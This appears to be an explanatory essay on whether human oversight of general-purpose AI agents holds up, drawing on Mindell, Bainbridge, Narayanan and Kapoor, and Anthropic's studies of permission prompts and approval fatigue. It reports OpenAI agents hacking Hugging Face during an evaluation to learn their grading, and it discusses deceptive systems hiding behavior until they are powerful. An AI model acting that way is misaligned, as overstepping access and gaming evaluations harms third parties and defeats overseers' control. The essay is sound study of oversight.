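# Whether the human-in-the-loop thesis holds for general-purpose AI agents and loss of control

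## What the human-in-the-loop thesis says

The human-in-the-loop thesis is that automation changes what people do in advanced systems but does not eliminate them. David Mindell, a historian of engineering at MIT who has also built undersea robots and autonomous aircraft, argued for it at book length in *Our Robots, Ourselves* (2015). For example, software can fly an airliner for hours and, in some conditions, land it, but airlines still put pilots in the cockpit. It is less clear whether something similar will hold for a company that runs thousands of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in software with little supervision. Such a company may have people who control the agents, people who only appear to control them, or nobody in that role.

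### Mindell's argument

Mindell takes his evidence from places people cannot easily go, chiefly the deep ocean, the high atmosphere and space. He argues that people working there had to adopt robotics and automation sooner than people in more familiar settings, so he treats these places as a preview of ordinary life. Mindell concludes that, whatever robots may do in a laboratory, people "tend to add more human approvals and interventions" as the machines come closer to human lives and costly equipment. He contrasts this conclusion with three myths.

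The myth of linear progress is the idea that vehicles evolve from having people aboard, to remote control, to full autonomy. Mindell quotes the political scientist Peter W. Singer, who wrote that policymakers and the technology itself were pushing humans out of the loop, and replies that there is no evidence of technology doing this on its own. The myth of replacement is the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell says automation more often makes a task more complicated and adds to the workload or moves it to somebody else. The myth of full autonomy is the idea that a robot could work entirely on its own, now or in the future. Mindell's answer is closer to a definition than a finding. He argues that a machine operating independently of all human direction would be useless, and that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" that makes it useful.

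The Apollo landing computer gave Mindell the idea for the book. In a lecture at Google in autumn 2015, he explained that Neil Armstrong avoided a crater in the last moments of the first Moon landing by moving the computer from a highly automated targeting mode to a semi-automated one. Armstrong controlled the craft's attitude with his right hand and its rate of descent with a switch in his left, and his commands still went through the software. In the popular story, he switched the computer off and flew down by hand. Apollo's engineers had at first imagined an interface with two buttons, one to go to the Moon and one to come home. Soviet spacecraft of the time ran on analog computers, but they were more automated and left the crew little to decide. The American computer was digital, and for a couple of years in the 1960s it used 60% of the country's output of integrated circuits. Mindell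 infers that NASA used its better technology to give the astronauts finer control, and that the most automated machine is not necessarily the most advanced.

Mindell's evidence from the deep sea is more modest. James Kinsey, an engineer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, wanted autonomous vehicles to trace the plumes from hydrothermal vents back to their source, using a probabilistic model of how the plumes spread. He eventually came to think he had focused on the wrong kind of autonomy. The model rested on assumptions that might fail in a new place, where people could notice things the vehicle's program did not allow for. If a vehicle suddenly turned southwest, the crew could not tell whether this was a malfunction or a decision by its software. The vehicles were also expensive, and people want to know where expensive equipment is. Such vehicles work alone for a day or two at a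 time, but Mindell told Ben Guarino in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)* that they always return to the ship to exchange data and energy, which limits their autonomy in space and time.

The thesis is compatible with disaster, because it concerns whether people are present, and people who are present can still do their part badly. Mindell opens the book with Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had clogged the airspeed sensors, the automation switched itself off, and two surprised pilots lost control of an aircraft that had been flying straight and level. He counts the crash as a failure of people and machine together.

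### The scale of automation and the "perfect five"

Three terms describe how much control a person has over an automated system. A person is *in the loop* if they must approve each action, or each action of a given kind, before it happens. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while they watch and can step in. A person is *out of the loop* if they can neither approve actions nor step in.

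Engineers have an older and finer scale. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of how people might operate underwater robots, sets out ten levels of automation. The table below follows the condensed version reprinted in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011). The right-hand column roughly matches the levels to the three terms.

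| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Chooses and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides whether to take it |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
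| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop if there is still time to stop or undo the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | The same, for a person who thinks to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Mostly out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Out of the loop |

Mindell says engineers should aim for the "perfect five". He explained to Guarino that the user should be able to move up and down the scale at will as circumstances change, working at an 8 or 9 in one moment and a 2 or 3 in another. The term does not mean level 5 in the table, or a machine that does half the work.

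A cargo helicopter he helped design shows what this involves. The aircraft scans the terrain and picks its own landing zone, but a marine on the ground with 15 minutes of training can order it to go away, circle or choose another spot. Marines who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan had told the team that a ten-ton helicopter bearing down on them by itself would be terrifying, so the engineers built the software around a few simple states that a person could predict and kept the complicated algorithms inside each state.

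Johnson and colleagues point out that Sheridan and Verplank wrote the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole systems. Someone who calls a system "level 6" usually hasn't said which of its actions they mean. This limitation matters for AI agents because a company might let an agent read files at level 10 and send payments at level 5 within the same minute.

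Mindell also relies on *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), in which the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, wrote that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier or sailor is. He repeats the line in his book and talks. The board used it for a different purpose, in a section arguing that levels of autonomy are a poor guide to design, partly because people misread Sheridan's scale as a series of steps to climb. That argument is slightly at odds with a slogan that includes a number, although most of the objection doesn't apply to a "five" that can move up and down.

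The Defense Science Board had concluded that the armed forces were using too little autonomy, in some cases because military leaders pictured computers taking uncontrolled action. It offered the comparison with soldiers to calm that fear, and added that humans supervise all systems "to some degree". But a soldier under orders can act for hours without asking permission, so the comparison is consistent with machines doing the same. It lends little support to the idea that a person approves, or even watches, what a machine does.

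### Three claims in one thesis

Mindell runs together three claims that need different kinds of support. They are a *historical regularity*, a *wrapper claim* and a *recommendation*.

Historically, when autonomous systems have moved from the laboratory into use, with lives or costly equipment at stake, people have reined in the autonomy. In an October 2015 interview with IEEE Spectrum, Mindell said that the book contains 30 to 40 examples and that human judgment and experience tempered the autonomy in every one. He told MIT News, in *Robots and us*, that he had "40 years' worth of examples" and was not arguing from first principles. One example is the Predator drone. Mindell told Guarino that its designers first imagined an aircraft that would not even need a ground station, but the system they ended up with takes more than 150 people to operate.

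This is a claim about what has happened so far, and it could stop being true. When someone at Google asked Mindell whether the perfect five would still apply in 20 years, he said he thought so, but that his argument was empirical and the future could prove him wrong. A perfect score over 30 to 40 cases is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Mindell chose the cases to illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how often it fails. Most of them also involve vehicles, and in most a mistake could kill someone or lose an expensive machine.

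The wrapper claim is that every useful machine has people around it somewhere, who set its purpose, write its code or wait for its results. Mindell counts the programmers even if they finished their work years ago, and he compares operating such a system to cooperating with a ghost. The claim is close to true by definition, so it offers little assurance about control. A landmine has a wrapper, since somebody designed it and somebody laid it, but nobody controls it when a stranger steps on it. Asked at Google about weapons, Mindell himself brought up landmines as autonomous weapons that many people consider ethically unacceptable. He half concedes the difficulty in *Our Robots, Ourselves*, where he writes that an automatic landing is under the control of programmers who gave the instructions months or years earlier, and adds in brackets that we may need to update our notions of "control".

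Mindell recommends that engineers aim for the perfect five, meaning autonomy that the people using it can understand, trust and turn up or down. He presents this as a judgment about what is worth building, since people choose the kind of progress they want. The roboticist Ken Goldberg, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, took its essential challenge to be designing the interfaces that keep humans in the loop, but Mindell asks for more. He said at Google that no interface will rescue a system that behaves unpredictably, so designers have to build for the human relationship from the core of the software outwards.

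One of the three claims can fail while the others hold. If the regularity ended next year, the recommendation might still be good advice, perhaps even more urgent. The wrapper claim is compatible with almost any outcome, including a catastrophe. Anyone whom the thesis reassures about AI agents is therefore relying on the regularity, which is the claim based on submersibles, aircraft and spacecraft.

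### What an agent does and where a person could stand

An AI agent is a system built on a general-purpose AI model that turns a goal into steps and carries them out with software tools. Suppose an employee asks an agent to find out why some customers received wrong invoices and to fix the problem. The model plans to search the billing records, find the fault in the code, correct it, run the tests and send new invoices. It then writes a request to use a tool, such as a database search. Ordinary software runs the search and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final report or someone stops it. By then the agent may have read thousands of records, changed a program and written to several hundred customers, all in less time than the employee would have needed to read the records.

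A person can enter this cycle at several points. An employee in the loop would have to approve, for example, every change to the code or every message to a customer, typically by answering a *permission prompt*, the agent's request for the user's approval before it acts. An employee on the loop would watch the agent's activity as it happened and could halt it, while a manager who reads a summary the next morning is neither in the loop nor on it.

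Mindell asks of any automated system where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when. The same questions apply to AI agents, and companies have not settled the answers. Axios (2025) reported in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that agents need less supervision than chatbots, and that it was still "up for grabs" who the humans are, what the loop is and where people fit into it.

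In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) offer two useful terms for the difference between the employee with the prompt and the manager with the summary. They reserve *control* for operational measures that people take before or during a system's operation to prevent failures, such as a fixed limit on payments or a requirement for prior approval. *Oversight* is what people do afterwards, or at the level of management and policy, and includes audits, appeals, accident reports and legal liability. These help people to detect failures, repair the damage or give someone a reason to avoid the next one. Oversight can prevent harm only through control, since an alarm is useful only if whoever hears it can stop the machine. Mindell's wrapper includes both control and oversight, as well as much that is neither.

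Manheim and Homewood argue that putting a human in the loop provides control only under certain conditions. If someone's job is to approve a decision that the software has in effect already made, they add only a "veneer" of human oversight to an automated process. Oversight can work when designers build the system around the person's judgment and the person can understand what is happening quickly enough to use it. When a system runs too fast for that, or having a person at every step would cost too much, limits set in advance may be the only workable form of control. Engineers routinely control fuel-injector pumps this way because they know the whole system and every situation in which the limits must hold. That knowledge is much harder to get for an agent that accepts almost any goal.

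Loss of control has several competing definitions, but at its core it means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is very costly or impossible. Mindell did not develop his thesis with loss of control in mind. He told an audience at Google that a poorly designed robot is much more likely to kill you than an evil one.

People who ask whether his conclusion carries over to AI agents tend to take one of four positions. The first is that people will keep control because those who stand to lose from an agent's mistakes will insist on approvals, much as the users of aircraft and submersibles did. The second is that people will still give approval but will lack the attention, knowledge, time or power to change the outcome. The third is that competition will remove people altogether because, as the AI researcher John Schulman suggested in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, companies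 run by AIs might operate a lot faster than companies run by humans. The fourth is that the thesis is advice about how to build agents, and nothing guarantees that people will follow it.

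## The case that people will keep control of AI agents

An AI agent works for somebody. When an agent repairs a billing system, an employee has set the goal, a company pays for the run, accountants and customers use the result, and someone can end the run if it goes badly. By Mindell's reasoning, these people will insist on a say because the agent's mistakes affect them. The marines got a way to wave off Mindell's cargo helicopter, and a company whose agent has sent 300 customers the wrong invoice will likewise want to see the next batch before it goes out.

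Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence on who sets the goal. It analyzes about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's agent for programming work. An AI model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or to Claude, Anthropic's model. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. A single instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

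People who understood the task also got better results. Novices achieved verifiable success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of the subject. That gives employers a commercial reason to keep competent people working with their agents. But the sample includes only interactive sessions, in which a person and the agent exchange messages. Anthropic excluded non-interactive use, which it describes as a substantial share of activity, so the figures can't show how often agents work without a person involved.

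People who set an agent's goal and pay for its work have a motive to keep control of it, but that doesn't give them the means. The power to end a run is little help to an employee who doesn't learn about the wrong invoices until the next morning. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a much fuller account of what those means might be.

### Limiting what AI systems can do

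In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They offer this as a worldview and a median forecast, not a proof, and they leave military AI out of the analysis. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which had large effects but remained tools.

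They begin by focusing on power instead of intelligence, and define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. On this view, an AI system's intelligence matters less than what it can change in the world.

In the feared route to loss of control, growing capability first gives AI systems more power, and systems with enough power then escape control. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so they look for a way to block one of these two steps. People who worry about superintelligence tend to despair of blocking the first and concentrate on alignment, which means getting a system's aims to match what people want, so that even a very powerful system does no harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead block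 the first step by stopping capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

It is plausible that people will keep control of AI agents, because much of an agent's power comes from things people give it, such as passwords, budgets and permission to send messages. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many of the limits on AI systems are, and should be, external to them. A system cannot remove such a limit by improving its own design. For example, becoming a better programmer does not give an agent the authority to sign a company's checks.

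An agent can act faster than anyone can follow, which could make it hard to control, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that few real tasks require superhuman speed. When one does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automation for the fast parts and people keep control of the whole. Similarly, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated high-frequency trading probably played a part, new curbs on financial trading included circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

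Many of the controls they recommend come from cybersecurity and the engineering of other hazardous systems. Under the principle of *least privilege*, for example, the billing agent might get access to the billing records but not to the payroll. It would make its corrections in a copy of the program, so that an engineer could reverse them. A circuit breaker would stop it if it tried to send more than 50 messages in an hour, and a fail-safe would restore the old billing program if the new one malfunctioned. Auditors would examine the agent before the company started using it and at intervals afterwards. Monitoring software would alert an employee to unusual behavior, and this is the only one of these controls that requires a person's attention while the agent is working.

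Narayanan and Kapoor expect this sort of work to make up a growing share of human jobs. Before the Industrial Revolution, most jobs were manual labor. Today, much of what people do in a factory is monitor assembly lines, program robots, check quality and respond to breakdowns. Specifying what an agent should do will also take more effort than people expect, as it does when outsourcing software development. They think market forces will drive most of the change, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense", and that regulation should reinforce it. They admit that companies will always be tempted to hand over larger tasks from end to end.

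Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to systems that pursue the wrong goal. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws on the way, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They call deception an engineering problem, even though a deceptive system might behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for signs of deception, and strengthen the defenses of whatever the model might attack.

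### The concession about approvals

The strongest case for human control offers little support for keeping a person in the loop. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term for human approval of every AI decision or action, and they think it has a very limited role because in most settings it gives up much of the benefit of automation. They write that either the person ends up approving decisions without real scrutiny or a less safe competitor wins. The second and third positions on Mindell's thesis make much the same two claims, so the optimists and the pessimists agree about universal approval.

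The concession moves the dispute to other kinds of oversight. Experiments in which people approve dangerous commands are strong evidence against permission prompts, but they leave this argument mostly intact because it does not rely on anyone reading the prompts. To refute it, a critic would have to show that companies give agents far more access than the agents need, that alarms do not reach anyone in time, or that agents get around the limits.

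This also makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position somewhat different from Mindell's. Mindell found people adding both approvals and interventions, while Narayanan and Kapoor keep the interventions and drop most of the approvals. Many of their other measures need nobody present once they are set up. For example, a limit of 50 messages an hour works even when everyone at the company is asleep, but like any limit set in advance, it covers only the problems its author foresaw.

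### How people supervise Claude Code

The best evidence on whether people do replace approval with something else is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. They also sampled 998,481 individual tool calls from the interface through which other companies build on Anthropic's models, but they could not reliably join these into sessions. Claude classified the material because privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting it by hand.

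By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. This amounts to a move from in the loop to on the loop, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would hope to see.

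Claude often stopped on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping, at 35% of stops, was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% were to request approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, though it warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. They also depend on the agent recognizing its own uncertainty and being willing to reveal it, so they are less reliable when the agent is confidently wrong or hiding something.

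Users may interrupt more often for reasons other than greater vigilance. Switching to automatic approval could itself raise the rate, because users who could once reject a bad action at the approval prompt now have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The comparison also covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so those who reached 750 sessions did so within a few months and are unusually heavy users.

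Above all, an interruption rate doesn't measure whether people caught the harmful actions. If ten of 1,000 turns contain something harmful and users interrupt 9% of all turns, those 90 interrupted turns might include all ten harmful ones or none. Finding out would require a separate count of harmful actions, which the study doesn't have. An interruption can also come too late, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds and an agent can delete a file in much less time.

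In 32% of interruptions, users wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others had received enough help. These users seem to have been steering the work, which is useful but quite different from stopping a disaster. The published list covers only common reasons, so some users may also have interrupted to stop dangerous actions.

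In the wider sample of tool calls, about 80% came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. The last figure is the most encouraging for Narayanan and Kapoor, because reversibility is one of the controls they recommend. It still amounts to 8,000 irreversible actions per million, and Anthropic's example of one is sending an email to a customer. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Human involvement also fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so people seem to supervise less when the work is harder to follow.

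Nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, which is unusually easy to supervise because a programmer can test the code before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that in other fields, checking an agent's output may take as much expertise as producing it, and that the shift to watching agents may be slower or take a different form.

### Whether AI will outperform people who use AI

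If checking an agent takes expertise, human control depends partly on whether people have enough of it. Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic largely because they expect that AI systems will not be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI. A supervisor who is about as capable as an agent can understand what it is doing and is hard to talk into a bad decision. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are relatively few real-world tasks where AI can far outperform people the way it does at chess. At other tasks, they argue, much of the remaining error comes from the randomness of the world, and people are already close to the best possible performance.

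They therefore predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Evidence against the forecasting prediction appeared quickly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. A system from Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, but the institute said the overall results fit parity better than outperformance.

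There are good reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts came from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems compared with them kept improving. Dominus (2026) found a different problem with the market questions, which gave forecasters the current market price. Of 527 human and AI forecasters, 442 did worse than the price, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. A forecaster could therefore score well by staying close to the market price.

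A live contest avoids the first of these problems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, in which ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero means the two sides did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, just after Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. They scored −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer, when the difference was far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

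Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who now works with an AI forecasting company, judged them close to top human performance. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that AI would match the very best forecasters in about six months.

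The prediction as written has held so far, because AI roughly matches trained people and has not clearly passed them. But we would expect rough parity for a while whether or not human forecasters are near a natural limit. If they are, the bots' scores should now level off. If the scores keep climbing, Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong. None of these contests compares AI with people who are using AI, which is the comparison in their premise. Good Judgment argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the answer is superforecasters plus AI, but this has not yet been demonstrated.

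The evidence on persuasion is thinner, and the prediction about it remains open. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that participants in experiments usually have to change an opinion, which requires no sacrifice, or give up something small, such as a £20 bonus that goes to charity. A critical reply from 2026, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, cites a controlled study in which GPT-4, given personal information, was more persuasive than human opponents in most one-on-one debates. It also cites suicides that people have linked to conversations with chatbots. The study didn't test whether GPT-4 could persuade people to act against their own interest. The deaths are a serious warning about vulnerable users, but they don't show that AI is better at manipulating people than a trained human is.

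The critic's best argument is that the premise becomes nearly true by construction if the standard of comparison is always a person plus AI, because every improvement in AI then counts as an improvement in the person. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov argued for years that a human and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone, but by the critic's account the human had stopped adding anything by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that a chess player can now hardly do better than defer to the machine, and they attribute this to speed. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives protein-structure prediction and theorem proving as cases where AI has pulled ahead in work without time pressure.

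A person who accepts every move the computer suggests is as capable as the computer but controls nothing. Control requires that people can tell when an agent is doing the wrong thing, which is sometimes much easier than doing the task. A mathematician with proof-checking software can confirm a proof that no human could have found. So Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about capability and still be right about control wherever checking is easy. Their case would be weaker for a business strategy or a long legal negotiation, where an error might take years to appear.

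Some AI developers are less sure that the gap between AI and people will stay manageable. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their reason was that even a perfectly aligned AI vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). Altman and Brockman think people will have to set the kind of limit that Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world to impose.

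### What Narayanan and Kapoor changed their minds about

Kapoor and Narayanan have kept revising their view as agents have improved. In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $900. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), writing with three colleagues in their newsletter, complained that Google had not defined human intervention or said whether the final run needed manual restarts or approvals. They still accepted the project as further evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

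A series of incidents at AI companies was a harder test of the thesis. In the most prominent one, hundreds of OpenAI agents gained internet access during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, argue that known control methods would have prevented this and that OpenAI had not taken adequate precautions. If so, the incident supports their claim that external limits work but weakens their claim that companies will impose them. They write that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions.

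They also admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. This matters to the argument about the paperclip robot, which depends on people noticing a system's bad behavior in some minor setting and redesigning it. OpenAI's agents did show their bad behavior during a test, but they attacked another company in the process.

Kapoor and Narayanan say they also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at cybersecurity. Hacking is hard to fit into their theory that power consists of access people grant. People can withhold access from a very capable agent, but an agent that can break into computers can take access nobody granted. Kapoor and Narayanan treat this as a specific and urgent risk that calls for better defenses, not as evidence that every capable agent will escape control.

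They think other parts of the framework have held up. The agents' behavior became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done, and the reaction was fierce. This gives society a chance to respond before the failures get worse. *AI is Not Normal Technology* had already objected to relying on this kind of correction, because developers in a race may tolerate errors to move faster, and a single failure could be too serious to correct.

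In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expected market forces to be the main thing keeping people in control. By September 2026, they wanted policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they wanted new standards for how those companies govern themselves. They remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability if companies and governments invest enough in it.

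## The case that human approval becomes nominal

Narayanan and Kapoor gave up on universal approval partly because they expect people to approve decisions without real scrutiny. If they are right, Mindell's regularity could hold for AI agents and still offer little protection, because oversight would be *nominal*, meaning that people would be present without affecting what happens. An employee who clicks "approve" on every batch of corrected invoices is in the loop by definition, even if they would approve an incorrect batch just as readily.

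Long before AI agents existed, psychologists argued that automation itself makes people worse at supervising it, so nominal approval need not be the fault of careless employees.

### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge examined what happens to people who supervise automated industrial plants and flight decks. She expected these supervisors to stay, much as Mindell did three decades later. She thought that automating some tasks would cost more than it was worth, and that the public would not accept dangerous systems with nobody in them. But she was concerned that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

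Experiments going back to 1950 had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. The more reliable the machine, the less there is to see, so a person watching for a rare fault will probably miss it. Bainbridge concluded that alarms have to detect these faults, but asked who would notice when an alarm stopped working. Requiring operators to keep a written log is a traditional way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

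Taking over is even harder, because physical skills fade without practice and people struggle to recall knowledge they seldom use. An expert who has spent years monitoring a plant may therefore perform like a beginner. Someone taking over also lacks a sense of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who must take over in an emergency doesn't have that time. The pilots of Air France flight 447 were in a similar position when their automation switched itself off. Bainbridge added that the operators of 1983 were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work manually, and that later generations would not have those skills.

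If a computer decides faster than its operator and takes more into account, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them, however much practice they have had. At most, the operator can judge whether the results look acceptable. Yet a company installs the computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. It is less of a problem where checking is much easier than doing, as with a computer-checked proof, but an employee approving an agent's changes to an unfamiliar billing program does not have that advantage.

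The most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may therefore require the most spending on operator training. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review written 30 years later, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

### From the control room to the AI agent

Supervisors who are paying attention can still go wrong through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. They may see evidence of a fault and side with the machine anyway. Lauren Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that automation bias makes a human in the loop a false source of security in military systems.

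Deferring to a machine is sometimes right. Kahn describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can. Under the flight manual, they must stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. A pilot can watch the whole launch because it lasts only seconds, but a coding agent may run for hours, and its supervisor has to work out which of several hundred actions to check.

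*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this older research to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It first argues that an agent's user has two roles, unlike a control-room operator, whose job is to watch the plant. An employee who asks an agent to fix some invoices mainly wants them fixed, but is also supposed to judge whether each step is safe, foresee its consequences and give permission. Every careful check delays the result, and the benefit is usually invisible because most steps are harmless. After enough approval requests, the employee stops paying close attention to them, a condition known as approval fatigue.

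In Mitchell and colleagues' account, oversight then weakens over time. People who delegate the work get less practice at it, so they become less able to recognize mistakes and more inclined to rely on the agent. Developers may also train later models on users' approvals. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could reward agents for writing confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would further weaken oversight of those later models.

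The evidence for these steps varies widely. The claim that people review agents superficially rests partly on studies of agents. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched an agent while it worked. One developer spent quite a while working out the code to change something as small as a font size, because the agent had written it. But 12 of the 17 worked at the same large technology company as the researchers. Passi also co-wrote both papers, so the two papers are not fully independent.

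The claims about automation bias and loss of awareness rest mostly on research into older automation and software that advises people on decisions. For loss of skill, Mitchell and colleagues combine the older research with studies of people using chatbots, including one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. They describe no study that followed people supervising agents for months and measured their skills before and after. The loop through training is a plausible prediction, which they present as a potential risk.

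Their slogan also goes a little further than this evidence supports. People's skills seem to weaken when they hand over the work, not when they oversee it. A developer who reads an agent's code line by line might well learn from it, and one of the 17 interviewees said they read and approve every line of serious software. But agents save the most time for people who don't read the code this closely.

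### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct test of permission prompts comes from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), in which Anthropic explains why automated approval would replace prompts as the default on most of its plans. Under automated approval, another AI model, rather than a person, reviews the agent's actions.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study, conducted in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic also tested its automated check on the same commands.

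People blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports these two totals and the number of commands that only one side blocked. The other cells in this table come from subtraction.

| | Person blocked it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
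| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. Bainbridge's argument about vigilance predicts this kind of decline.

Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 prompts contain a dangerous command. At the rates in the experiment, a human reviewer would miss about 8.6 of the ten, and the automated check would miss 1.1. People who work in long sessions may miss more, since they will see many of those prompts after their fiftieth. At a catch rate of 5%, they would miss 9.5 of the ten.

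Requiring human approval as well as the automated check raises the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because people caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed. If human and automated mistakes were unrelated, people should have caught about 16. The shortfall suggests that the commands the check missed were also unusually hard for people to spot. A good automated check also makes the remaining dangers rarer, and people are worst at noticing rare dangers.

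The exact figures warrant caution. Anthropic ran the comparison to justify a change to its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work for hours without interruption. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Someone guarding their own company's database might read more carefully. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated often try harder.

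Fatigue may not fully explain the decline from 17% to 5%. Testers who click quickly get through more prompts, so those who reached the fiftieth prompt may have been hastier from the start. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers or the automated check blocked safe commands during the experiment. That rate matters because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless.

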